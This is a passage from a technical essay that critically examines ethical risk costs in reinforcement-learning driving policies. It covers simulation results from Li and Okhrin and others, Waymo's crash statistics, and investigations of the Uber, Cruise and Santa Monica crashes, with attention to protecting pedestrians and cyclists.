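A more direct approach prioritizes moments by how dangerous they were. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Residual Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Safety-Critical Scenarios Decision-Making*, convert each moment's risk intensity into its probability of being sampled. They measure risk partly by time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. For pedestrians, they use post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Their risk model also includes events such as a pedestrian crossing or a vehicle cutting in.

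With such a rule, a severe danger retains its high priority after the critic has learned to predict it, so the policy keeps training on how to respond. But training may spend a lot of time on situations the policy already handles well. The rule would also need importance weights, for the same reason error-based replay does.

Wang and colleagues report that their method reduces collisions by up to 92 percent compared with conventional learning methods. But the method also includes a second, smaller network that corrects unsafe actions, so the reduction can't be attributed to the replay rule alone.

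Neither of their time measures accounts for injury severity. They can also miss a close overtake, since a car and a cyclist on parallel paths have no predicted collision and never occupy the same spot. A designer who already has an ethical cost could use it as the replay priority, as long as its collision estimate detects close passes. Combining this priority with prediction error might work better than using either alone, because it would favour moments that are harmful or poorly predicted.

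### Keeping dangerous moments in a separate buffer

Another option is to store dangerous steps separately and draw a fixed share of each batch from them. Schaul and colleagues describe an early version by Narasimhan and colleagues, which divided experience by whether the reward was positive or negative, and point out that this works only where such a division makes sense. In driving, steps can naturally be divided by whether they led to a safety violation.

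*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses two buffers of this kind to train a network that estimates the probability of remaining safe over the next few moments. According to the paper, violations become rare as the policy improves, so a single buffer gradually fills with safe driving. Further training then erases what the network learned from earlier failures, and it may miss the same danger when it returns. A separate buffer keeps examples of those failures available for training.

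According to the paper, the unsafe buffer should help keep the predicted probabilities accurate, but this depends on the share of each batch that comes from it. Suppose one step in 1,000 is unsafe overall, and a particular kind of pass is unsafe one time in 100. If half of each batch comes from the unsafe buffer and training applies no correction, the network's predicted probability that the pass is unsafe will be 91 percent. A smaller share would reduce the error, and weighting the examples by their real frequency would remove it.

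Old failures can also skew the network's estimates. A close call from the first hour of training may have happened because the policy steered erratically, and the current policy might handle the same situation safely. The estimates should reflect outcomes under the current policy, so a developer would occasionally have to run that policy in the old situations.

### Generating dangerous situations

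No form of replay can add a danger that the car has never encountered. Li and Okhrin trained on 1,300 recorded scenes. If no cyclist in those scenes swerves round a pothole, a policy won't learn to allow for that swerve, however often it replays them.

Developers can instead create hard situations on purpose. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains an adversary to disturb the driving policy and expose failures such as collisions. In many earlier methods, the adversary's goal was the exact opposite of the car's, and it attacked continuously. Here the adversary has a separate goal, so it can focus on causing safety failures while the car learns to balance safety with efficiency. Because these failures are still rare, the method uses two buffers so that the car learns from both normal driving and attacks.

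For pedestrians and cyclists, the adversary would have to control their movements, for example by making a cyclist swerve or a child step out from behind a parked van. These movements would need realistic limits. If the adversary could make a cyclist jump two metres sideways, the driving policy could avoid every collision only by never passing anyone.

A cost limit is also much stricter in training than in traffic when generated scenes make danger more common. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0.1 on a normal drive and 5 on a drive where a cyclist swerves. If a tenth of training drives include a swerve, its average cost is 0.59, just within a limit of 0.6. If only one real drive in 10,000 includes one, its average cost on the road is about 0.1. A developer can train the policy on generated scenes and check the limit on ordinary ones, but the result will then depend on how often the ordinary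 scenes include a swerve.

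## What simulation studies found about harm and comfort

A policy can stay within its cost limit during training and still drive dangerously in new situations, so researchers test it on scenes held out of training. Li and Okhrin trained their agents on 1,300 scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains recordings from six American cities, and tested them on 75 others. Each agent trained for 1.5 million steps, or about 42 hours of driving if each step was one simulator tick of a tenth of a second.

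In the current version of their paper, from November 2025, Li and Okhrin report 25 to 45 percent fewer conflicts than other methods at matched rates of task success. Traffic researchers usually use "conflict" to mean a near miss. The result covers two interactive benchmarks and five training runs, each from a different random starting point. Measures of comfort stayed within 5 percent.

The August 2025 version gives the risk for each agent on the Waymo scenes only. The November figures are the better summary because they come from more than one benchmark, but the August figures help show which parts of the method matter. The table gives averages and spreads at a cost limit of 0.6.

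| Training method | Risk to others | Risk to the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0.398 ± 0.177 | 0.082 ± 0.054 |
| Ethical cost as a penalty | 0.158 ± 0.135 | 0.045 ± 0.015 |
| Ethical cost limit, no prioritised replay | 0.165 ± 0.135 | 0.049 ± 0.020 |
| Ethical cost limit, no memory | 0.213 ± 0.193 | 0.046 ± 0.023 |
| Full agent, selfish cost limit | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.041 ± 0.014 |
| Full agent, ethical cost limit | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.029 ± 0.016 |

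The selfish cost includes only the risk to the ego vehicle. The first two agents have no cost limit, so the limit set for the others does not affect their results. Compared with an agent trained on the reward alone, the full agent with the ethical cost reduced the risk to others by 82 percent and the risk to itself by 65 percent.

### Which differences are large

The gap between the ethical agent and the reward-only agent is 0.327, about 2.4 times the typical spread of the two. The ethical agent beats the version without prioritised replay by 0.9 times the spread, the penalty version by 0.8 times and the selfish agent by only 0.4 times.

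A gap smaller than the spread can still be reliable if it comes from enough tests. Li and Okhrin do not define the ± figures. If they are standard deviations across the 75 scenes, the uncertainty in each average is roughly its spread divided by √75. The advantage over the penalty version is then about five times its own uncertainty, and the advantage over the selfish agent about 2.4 times. If the figures instead describe variation across, say, five training runs, the advantage over the penalty version is only 1.3 times its uncertainty, and the only clear result is that every agent with a cost beats or nearly beats the reward-only agent.

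Results at the other two limits suggest that training runs vary a good deal. As the limit tightens, the full agent's risk to others falls from 0.099 to 0.088 to 0.071 with the ethical cost, but with the selfish cost it rises from 0.119 to 0.157 and then falls to 0.099. These changes in the selfish figures are larger than the 0.028 gap between the ethical and selfish agents at a limit of 0.6. The rise also contradicts the paper's text, which describes a reduction at each step in both modes. The selfish agent's risk to itself, the only risk included in its cost, was lowest at the loosest limit.

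The August tables allow ten like-for-like comparisons between the ethical and selfish costs, across four training methods and up to three limits. Each cost gave the lower risk to others in five comparisons. The ethical cost did so in all three comparisons with the full agent, and the selfish cost did so in all three with the version that had no memory.

The best reply is that the weaker agents are a poor test of any cost because they did not learn to keep it within the limit. In the training curves, only the full agent did. That is a fair defence, but it leaves only three comparisons to support the claim that the ethical cost protects others better than a selfish one.

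Those three comparisons are also flawed because the selfish and ethical costs measure different things, so a limit of 0.6 on each need not be equally strict. In the earlier three-person example, overtaking the cyclist has an ethical cost of about 1.02 and a selfish cost of about 0.001. The risks in the August tables are much larger than in that example, so the selfish limit probably did constrain the agent, but not necessarily as much as the ethical limit did. The ethical agent may have been safer for everyone simply because its limit was tighter.

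This would also explain why the ethical agent put itself at less risk than the selfish one at two of the three limits, a result Li and Okhrin call surprising. They attribute it to interactions in traffic that also benefit a car when it cooperates. They may be right, but a selfish agent could drive just as cooperatively if that were the safest choice for itself. Comparing the two agents at equal travel times would help to separate the explanations.

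The penalty version had more than twice the ethical agent's risk to others, but that may only reflect its single set of penalty weights.

### Why a selfish car protects some people

At a limit of 0.6, the selfish agent achieved 91 percent of the ethical agent's reduction in risk to others. This is mostly because the same collision probability enters the risk of both parties, so a car that avoids collisions to reduce its own risk also reduces the risk to whoever it would have hit.

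A selfish cost, which counts only harm to the ego vehicle's occupants, protects some road users more than others. When two cars of equal weight collide, the harm model gives both cars' occupants the same change in speed, so the crash is as harmful to the ego vehicle's occupants as to the other car's. A pedestrian hardly changes the car's speed. Under the printed harm curve, hitting a stationary car of equal weight at 50 km/h gives the ego vehicle's occupants a harm of about 0.038, while hitting a pedestrian at the same speed gives them 0.013. A selfish cost therefore penalizes hitting the stopped car about three times as much as hitting the pedestrian.

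The difference between an ethical and a selfish cost should therefore be greatest for pedestrians and cyclists. But the August tables combine everyone outside the car into one figure, so they can't be used to confirm this. Suppose nine-tenths of the measured risks were to drivers, and training cut these from 0.40 to 0.04 but left the risk to pedestrians at 0.40. The average would still fall by 81 percent, to 0.076.

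Li and Okhrin describe individual scenes, two of which include a cyclist whom the full agent treats with care. Those scenes make the worst case unlikely. Separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicle occupants would show whether it occurs, and the simulator already distinguishes these groups.

### A score that the agents trained on

The risks in the table come from the same formulas for collision probability and harm that were used to train the agents. An agent can lower its score by driving more safely or by exploiting errors in the formulas, such as by making close passes that the two-stage method scores as zero. The comparison is biased against the reward-only agent, which never trained on the formulas and so couldn't learn to exploit them. Using true future paths for pedestrians and cyclists in both training and testing adds to the problem.

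The scale of the score is also doubtful, as it was for the peak risk of 0.7 in the left-turn scene. Even the reward-only agent's average of 0.398 is higher than the harm that the printed curve gives for two equal cars meeting head-on at 80 km/h each. The ratios between agents still hold if one error multiplies every risk by the same factor, but not if it flattens the differences between severe and mild collisions.

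A researcher can meet the first objection by using a measure that no agent was trained on. Li and Okhrin recorded the shortest time to collision and the highest risk to others at each moment. They counted a moment as undesirable if the time was under 2 seconds and the risk was above 0.25. The reward-only agent had the most undesirable moments, followed by the selfish agent, and the ethical agent had only three isolated ones.

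This is useful evidence that the improvement is real, at least for drivers. But Li and Okhrin measured time to collision only between the ego vehicle and other vehicles, so the test provides little information about pedestrians and cyclists. The two values in a pair may also concern different road users, such as a car ahead with a short time to collision and a cyclist alongside who faces the risk.

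The November result is better in this respect because a count of conflicts depends less on the harm curve than an ethical cost does. It shows an improvement of 25 to 45 percent, much smaller than the 82 percent in the August risk figures. The two figures measure different things against different baselines, so the November figure does not correct the August one, but it is still the better starting point for estimating how much safer such a policy is.

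### The cyclist scene and three others

Li and Okhrin also describe four test scenes, all at a cost limit of 0.6. In the first, the car follows a cyclist while dense traffic fills the oncoming lane. The reward-only agent begins 3.2 seconds from a collision with the cyclist. Like the other agents, it steers slightly sideways so that its path no longer meets the cyclist's, which makes the time to collision infinite. It then immediately tries to overtake, leaving an uncomfortably small gap at the side.

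The versions without prioritised replay and without memory attempt similar passes. The full agent stays behind the cyclist until the scene ends, and the highest risk it creates for anyone is about 0.1. Its cost function gives cyclists no extra weight.

Time to collision does not account for parallel paths, so it indicated no danger just as the reward-only agent began the manoeuvre that endangered the cyclist. The sideways gap would be a better measure of this scene, and researchers could compare it with the 1.5 m that German law requires in town.

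It is also unclear why the full agent waited. It may have learned to keep clear of cyclists, or it may have been avoiding the oncoming cars, for which its training used proper forecasts with some spread. Running the same scene with an empty oncoming lane would distinguish the two. If the agent then moved well over and passed, it had sensibly waited for the oncoming traffic in the original scene. If it squeezed past, it had learned nothing about cyclists, and if it still waited, it might simply be overcautious.

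The second scene with a cyclist gives better evidence of careful driving. The car is driving straight with a cyclist to its right when another vehicle turns right onto the road ahead. After one second, the full agent drifts slightly left to give the cyclist room and settles to a steady speed. It then lets the other vehicle in, though it doesn't have to. The other three agents keep driving fairly fast. By the sixth second, the reward-only agent and the agent without prioritised replay have hit the merging vehicle, and the agent without memory has narrowly missed it.

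In the remaining two scenes, the ego vehicle and an oncoming vehicle cross paths at a junction. When both are turning left, every agent gives way, but the reward-only agent does so late, with 0.4 seconds left before a collision. When the ego vehicle is going straight and the other turns across it, the reward-only agent fails to slow and crashes. The full agent and the one without memory slow down early and let the other vehicle finish its turn.

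Across the four scenes, the reward-only agent crashed twice and the full agent did not crash. Li and Okhrin picked these scenes because each poses a dilemma, so they illustrate behaviour but do not show how often it occurs. The August tables do not include a collision rate for all 75 test scenes. Even if an agent completed all 75 without a crash, its true crash rate would remain quite uncertain, since an agent that crashes in 4 percent of scenes would do the same about one time in twenty.

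### Planners that compare paths while driving

Other studies have tested a similar cost function in planners that calculate the risk of each candidate path as the vehicle drives. Geisslinger and colleagues ran three planners through 2,000 simulated scenarios and focused on the 100 highest risks, since most scenarios involve too little danger to reveal any difference. The ethical planner put less risk on vulnerable road users than a selfish planner that prioritized its own occupants. But when simulated crashes occurred, the harm to third parties was similar.

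The second finding is a warning, because the harm in a simulated crash is closer to what matters than the risk estimated beforehand. A planner that minimises estimated risk will almost always score well on that measure. If the estimates are sound, it should also have fewer or milder crashes.

Geisslinger and colleagues could reasonably reply that crashes are too rare for this test to find a moderate effect. Suppose a selfish planner crashes in 40 of 2,000 scenarios and an ethical one has a true crash rate a quarter lower. The expected difference is ten crashes, but its standard deviation is more than eight, so chance would often hide the effect. Similar harm in the crashes is therefore weak evidence against the ethical planner, but it does mean that the lower risk to pedestrians and cyclists remains an estimate.

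In 2026 simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, a car that minimised everyone's risk accepted up to 8.7 percent more risk itself to cut that of others by up to 22.3 percent. This looks more like a trade-off than Li and Okhrin's results do. A trade-off would be expected if both planners work properly, because a planner that minimises only its own risk at each moment should face less risk than one with any other aim. In most of the reported range, protecting others reduced their risk by a larger percentage than it increased the car's own.

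Bownds (2025) reproduces the summary of a scheme that gives each category of road user a different weight. It first assesses each road user's impact on the automated car, based on risk, then applies the weights and combines the results into a single "behavioral belief" that guides the decision. Its designers evaluated it on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving benchmarks. If scores start from the risk each person poses to the car, a pedestrian's score starts near zero, and the category weight has to be very large for the pedestrian to affect the decision.

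Tests of a weighting scheme have to use unweighted risks. Suppose a planner gives a cyclist's risk a weight of 3 and a driver's a weight of 1, then lowers the cyclist's risk from 0.006 to 0.004 while raising the driver's from 0.002 to 0.006. The weighted total falls from 0.020 to 0.018, but the unweighted total rises from 0.008 to 0.010. The planner may have been right to do this, but a reader who saw only the weighted totals would think it had reduced danger, when it had shifted risk from the cyclist to the driver.

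### Less harm at no cost in comfort?

Li and Okhrin judge comfort by acceleration and jerk. They treat accelerations below 1 m/s² as comfortable and those up to 2 m/s² as tolerable in livelier traffic. They treat jerk below 1 m/s³ as comfortable and associate jerk of 1 to 3 m/s³ with reduced comfort or a feeling of instability.

By these standards, every agent in the August version, including the reward-only agent, kept its acceleration comfortable. Unlike the ethical version, the selfish version of the full agent accelerated slightly harder than the rest and had some mildly uncomfortable jerk. Together with the 5 percent margin in the November version, this supports the claim that an ethical cost makes the ride little or no rougher.

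The claim is weaker than it seems, because the reward penalises jerk and the path planner smooths the policy's output, so every agent drives smoothly. Agents that share a planner like this will tend to have similar comfort scores regardless of how they weigh risk.

A defender of the design can reply that the planner underneath the policy is meant to keep the ride smooth. If it can, developers need not choose between comfort and safety, and passengers don't care which component is responsible. The policy could still have made the ride rough by demanding large changes of speed in short plans, but the ethical agent did not do this.

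That reply holds as long as the car sees danger coming. If a car reduces its speed by Δv over a plan of T seconds, with no acceleration at either end, the planner's polynomial gives

peak deceleration = 1.5 Δv / T and peak jerk = 6 Δv / T²

The longest plan lasts 2 seconds, in which the car can slow by 2 m/s, or about 7 km/h, without the jerk exceeding 3 m/s³. A car closing on a cyclist at 5 m/s would need three such plans to match the cyclist's speed. If it lost a third of the difference in each, the gap would shrink by 15 m. At the start of the cyclist scene, a collision is 3.2 seconds away, which at that closing speed means a gap of 16 m. Comfortable braking would therefore just avoid the collision if the car began at once.

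Gentle braking would not be enough for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. At 36 km/h, a car decelerating at a steady 2 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. A plan that stops it in 2 seconds needs only 10 m, but its deceleration peaks at 7.5 m/s² and its jerk at 15 m/s³. The printed reward deducts 15 points for that jerk, the same penalty as for hitting the pedestrian.

Hitting the pedestrian with ten seconds left loses about 120 points before discounting, including the later reward that the collision forfeits. If the chance of hitting the pedestrian is 10 percent, the expected loss from carrying on is 12 points, less than the 15 points lost by braking hard. Based on the reward alone, taking the chance would therefore be the better choice if no gentler manoeuvre were available. The ethical cost is meant to override this kind of calculation, but a smaller penalty for jerk in emergencies would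 reduce the need for it to do so.

A low average jerk is not always desirable. Passengers want to avoid needless braking, but everybody wants the car to brake hard when a child runs into the road. A measure that combines both kinds of braking gives a car a better score for failing to react. Researchers could report comfort only for moments when nobody was in danger, and separately report how hard the car braked when somebody was.

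Sideways comfort also needs its own figure, since the reward penalises jerk only along the road. Moving over half a metre for a cyclist in one 2-second plan gives a peak sideways jerk of about 3.8 m/s³, which already exceeds the August version's acceptable range. Tightening the comfort limits without exempting such moves would discourage the car from giving cyclists room.

### A planner that rarely braked for pedestrians

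A 2026 student project at Carnegie Mellon University gives an example of comfortable driving that endangers pedestrians. The project tested RAP, a planner that learns from recorded driving, in scenes where it should have stopped for pedestrians. With the car's original acceleration as input, RAP responded correctly in only 12.8 percent of scenes with one pedestrian and 29.5 percent of those with a group.

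The project team traced the failure to the training data. They analysed 103,173 scenes from nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving, and found that 75.7 percent contained only comfortable braking, defined as below 3 m/s². The hardest braking in the collection was 4.84 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 20 m to stop, whereas on a dry road it can brake at 8 m/s² and stop in 12 m.

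RAP stopped far more often when its input contained a harder acceleration. This fits the explanation and suggests that the planner had learned to continue braking already under way more than to start braking for a person. Because RAP did better with groups, the team also infer that it responds partly to how conspicuous people are. RAP may instead have done better because groups block more of the road, since a planner that only checked for a clear path would show the same pattern.

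EthicAR has an advantage here over a planner that copies drivers. Because it learns by trial and error, it can try an emergency stop in the simulator and learn that it works, even though no driver in the recordings made one. This requires scenes where someone needs the car to make an emergency stop. Both systems use data from ordinary traffic, in which careful drivers produce few such scenes.

The two projects also use different comfort limits. Braking at 2.5 m/s² is within the Carnegie Mellon team's comfortable range but outside even the tolerable range in Li and Okhrin's paper. Any statement that a policy "stays within comfort limits" therefore needs to include the limits used.

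### Traffic that follows a recording

When a simulator replays recorded traffic, other road users repeat the movements they made around the original car and don't react to the simulated one. If the original car slowed down and the simulated one doesn't, a driver who would have braked in real life keeps going and hits the simulated car.

Replayed road users don't react to the car, which could exaggerate the danger of bold driving. In the merging scene, two agents collided with a vehicle that should have given way to them, but a real driver might have seen them coming and waited. Replay could also hide danger, because a replayed cyclist never wobbles when a car squeezes past. The results therefore miss close passes that would frighten a real rider and might cause a fall.

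Replay can make cautious driving look unsafe too. A car that waits behind a cyclist where the original car went past may be hit from behind by a replayed vehicle whose real driver would have stopped. A policy can also learn to rely on the recording, because everyone in it moved in a way that fitted around the original car. If the policy stays close to that car's path and speed, it will be fairly safe in replay without having learned much about other people.

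Simulating drivers who react would remove some of these faults but introduce others, because the reactions come from a model. If the model makes every driver brake promptly for the automated car, pushing in will seem safe. Li and Okhrin describe the benchmarks in their November version as interactive. That is an improvement, and the reduction in conflicts on those benchmarks is the better guide to how their policy would perform among people who respond to it. They can also defend the policy's behaviour in the merging scene, because some drivers do fail to give way, and a car that allows for this is driving well even if most drivers would have stopped.

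### Time and unfinished trips

A car can reduce the risk to other people by not moving, so a reduction in risk is hard to interpret without the travel time and the share of trips completed. The August version of Li and Okhrin's paper reports neither for the test scenes. The training results give some evidence that the agents kept driving, because all four in the main comparison reached similar rewards, and a car that froze would have lost the rewards for speed and progress and the bonus for arriving.

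This rules out a car that stays stopped, but not one that drives too slowly. Over a fixed route, the speed term adds up to the same total at half the desired speed as at the full desired speed, so two agents can have equal rewards before discounting even if one takes twice as long.

Slower driving can also lower the risk score just by making the trip longer, if researchers average risk over time. Suppose two cars each create a risk of 0.5 for one second and none for the rest of the trip. One finishes in 10 seconds and the other in 20. Their average risks are 0.05 and 0.025, so the slower car seems twice as safe although it put people in the same danger. The total or peak risk for each trip would be the same for both cars.

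The November version partly answers the objection by comparing conflicts at matched rates of task success, which accounts for unfinished trips but not slow ones. Reporting trip times as well would take little extra effort, as the earlier motorway-merging study shows by giving merging times alongside costs and collisions. In heavy traffic, that study's full method was only about 0.3 seconds slower than training on the reward alone, a delay few passengers would notice.

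Waiting behind a cyclist may take much longer than that. If the cyclist rides at 18 km/h and the road would otherwise allow 36 km/h, each kilometre behind the cyclist adds 100 seconds to the trip. A town might well accept the delay for safer cycling, but some drivers behind the car would not. To find out how much safety the ethical cost adds for that time, researchers could adjust the agents until they all take equally long on the same routes, and then compare the danger to cyclists.

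## What crash records of driverless fleets add

Driverless taxis have covered enough distance for researchers to compare the injuries in their crashes with those in human driving. Waymo's record is the most useful because the company voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Other operators do not have to disclose theirs, so outsiders cannot easily calculate their crash rates.

### Injuries per mile

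By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of injury crashes over that distance with the number it would expect from human drivers in the same areas. The rates and ranges in the table are calculated from Waymo's figures.

| Crashes with an injury | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Waymo, per 100 million miles | Human drivers, per 100 million miles | Reduction (95% range) |
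|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 2.6 | 34 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 3.3 | 24 | 86% (74–94%) |
| All types | 183 | 1,024 | 67 | 377 | 82% (79–85%) |

The ranges cover only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes and leave out the uncertainty in the human figures, which are estimates. Waymo takes the human figures from police crash records for passenger vehicles on surface streets, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then raises them because, by a federal estimate, police never learn of 32 percent of injury crashes. Without that correction, human drivers would be expected to have 63 pedestrian crashes and 44 cyclist crashes, and the reductions would be smaller but still 89 and 80 percent.

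Waymo did this analysis itself, using public crash reports that federal rules require. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers, several by Waymo's researchers. The latest, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles, over which Waymo reports 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82 percent fewer with cyclists.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports 81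 percent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. These headline results combine all road users.

The results also vary by city. IIHS found 76 percent fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in San Francisco, but that figure covers injury crashes over a longer period. Safety claims about a city therefore need to specify the type of crash and the years covered.

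### Criticism of the comparison

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the figures mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that aggregate dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures and minor incidents.

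Waymo replies that comparing its cars with all current driving is the right way to measure their effect on current safety. It also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the gap. Waymo also argues that emergency braking systems in ordinary cars have not yet greatly reduced crashes with pedestrians and cyclists.

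That answers the objection about ordinary emergency braking, but Waymo's cars may still owe much of their record to detecting people sooner and braking faster. A car can do both without an explicit rule for dividing risk between a cyclist and a driver.

### Why the injury rate does not identify the objective

Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in several ways. Alcohol and phones do not impair their driving, their sensors cover every direction, and Waymo designs them to keep to the speed limit. They go where passengers ask, within areas the company has chosen. Any of these differences could reduce injuries regardless of the planner's objective.

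Attention alone may account for much of the reduction. Scanlon (2026) used 16 simulated conflicts to compare Waymo's software with NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and removed 93 percent of the serious injury risk, while the model prevented 10 and removed 84 percent. Sixteen conflicts are too few for a precise comparison, but they suggest that a person who always paid attention would also avoid most serious injuries.

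The mix of crashes might offer a better clue, because a planner that gave pedestrians and cyclists priority should reduce their injuries more than other people's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the crash types of driverless and human-driven cars, notes that if the rate of one crash type falls by a larger percentage than the total rate, that type's share of crashes also falls. In Waymo's comparison, pedestrian crashes make up about 9 percent of injury crashes for human drivers and 4 percent for Waymo. Cyclist crashes make up about 6 percent for human drivers and 5 percent for Waymo.

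Most of this contrast comes from rear-end crashes, which fell by only 48 percent, from an expected 169 to 88. A car can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind. Without rear-end crashes, the overall reduction is 89 percent, which is between the figures for cyclists and pedestrians. The record therefore gives no clear sign that either group receives special priority, though it does not rule this out.

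Braking to protect a cyclist could endanger the driver behind, so rear-end crashes matter here too. They make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but are still about half as frequent per mile as in human driving. Drivers behind a Waymo car therefore do not seem to face more risk than they do behind a human driver. However, the count includes crashes in which the Waymo car was behind, and the totals do not separate braking for a person from other braking.

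Waymo discloses little that helps interpret these patterns. It says on its safety pages that it assesses each new version of its software against acceptance criteria before release, but it gives no weights there for a pedestrian's risk against a passenger's, or for delay. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the fleet uses anything like an ethical cost, so its crash record is not evidence for or against one.

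The published injury counts also omit most of what the harm estimate is meant to capture. The pedestrian count rises by one whether the pedestrian is bruised or killed. Waymo separately reports 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than expected, but its summary does not break them down by type of road user. The summary also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, so it would omit a cyclist who fell after being frightened by a close pass.

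### Tempe: a forecast that kept starting again

Investigating a single crash can reveal which part of a risk calculation failed, but not how often it fails. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The human operator at the wheel was not watching the road.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was more than 100 m away. Its software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. After each change, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It repeatedly treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane, although she was walking steadily across the road.

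Until 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path. It then waited one second to respond, a delay Uber had built in to avoid braking for false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

While the system forecast that Herzberg would stay out of the car's path, her estimated collision probability, and therefore her estimated risk, would have been close to zero, however heavily a planner weighted pedestrians. The forecast was only one of several failures. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety management.

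### San Francisco: harm after the first impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath.

According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' order suspending Cruise's driverless permits, when the car moved again, it dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet and reached 7 mph. Cruise told NHTSA in a recall report the following month that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and so had ordered the car to leave the traffic lane.

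This case concerns the harm estimate. Geisslinger and colleagues' speed-change formula doesn't account for injuries to a person trapped under a moving car. The curve that Li and Okhrin print would put the harm at 7 mph at only about 0.02. A planner needs a separate rule for this situation, such as staying still after any contact with a person until someone has checked under the car.

A count of injury crashes would also miss the failure. The pedestrian was already hurt when the car stopped, so the crash would count once whether or not the car then dragged her.

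### Santa Monica: a child nobody could see

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was approaching in the other lane at 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The girl fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

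The preliminary account confirms that the car braked but doesn't give the impact speed. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts it at under 6 mph. Waymo also claims that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that this estimate came from a model the company was already using. It did not come from either federal investigation.

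If both speeds are right, the braking was valuable, because an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the kinetic energy of one at 6 mph. But the comparison starts when the child appears, so it does not account for how fast a careful driver would have approached.

A slightly lower approach speed could have prevented the contact. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253. If the car had been traveling at 15 mph, the square would have been only 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped the car before it reached her. Both speeds are approximate, so this is a rough calculation rather than a crash reconstruction.

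In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues that calling a crash unavoidable is unconvincing if a careful driver would have responded to the surrounding risk. NHTSA (2026) is investigating a similar question, including whether the car was appropriately cautious near a school at drop-off time, whether it kept to speed limits, and what it did after the impact. In Waymo's defence, the car was travelling 8 mph below the limit, though it had also just turned a corner.

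In June 2026, Waymo introduced a successor to NIEON, its model of a human driver. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it, and four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo. NIEON focuses on when a driver reacts, and Waymo says the new model can also represent a driver who anticipates danger and avoids the conflict altogether. Researchers could help settle the matter by running the new model from well before the child appears and seeing how fast it drives. The NTSB's investigation was still open in September 2026, and NHTSA's was open in June.

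The case concerns the probability of hitting someone the sensors have not yet detected. A planner that makes forecasts only for detected people assigns no risk to the gap between two stopped cars outside a school. To slow down in time, it has to allow for a child who may be there.

### Data that would isolate the effect

To test whether an ethical term in the planning objective reduces injuries, researchers would need an operator to change that objective and nothing else. The operator would publish the old and new weights and randomly assign the two versions to similar cars on the same streets and days, so that sensors, routes and attention were the same for both versions. Waymo's public totals don't allow this comparison because they pool all software versions.

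Even with this design, comparing injury counts would take too long. At Waymo's current rate of pedestrian injury crashes, each version would have to drive about 8.5 billion miles to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent reduction. That is roughly 31 times the total distance in Waymo's record.

Measuring passing distance would give an answer much sooner. If the gaps that cars leave when overtaking cyclists have a standard deviation of 0.4 m, about 1,000 independent overtakes on each version would be enough to detect a change of 5 cm. The operator should also report the car's speed. It should report the smallest gaps separately from the average, because a policy could leave more room on most passes and still pass a few cyclists very closely.

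Hard-braking rates would help to show which road users the change puts at greater risk. The record of each event should include whether a pedestrian or cyclist was in danger and how close the next vehicle was behind. If hard braking for pedestrians and cyclists increased without an increase in dangerously short gaps behind, that would suggest the new objective protects them without moving much risk to following drivers.

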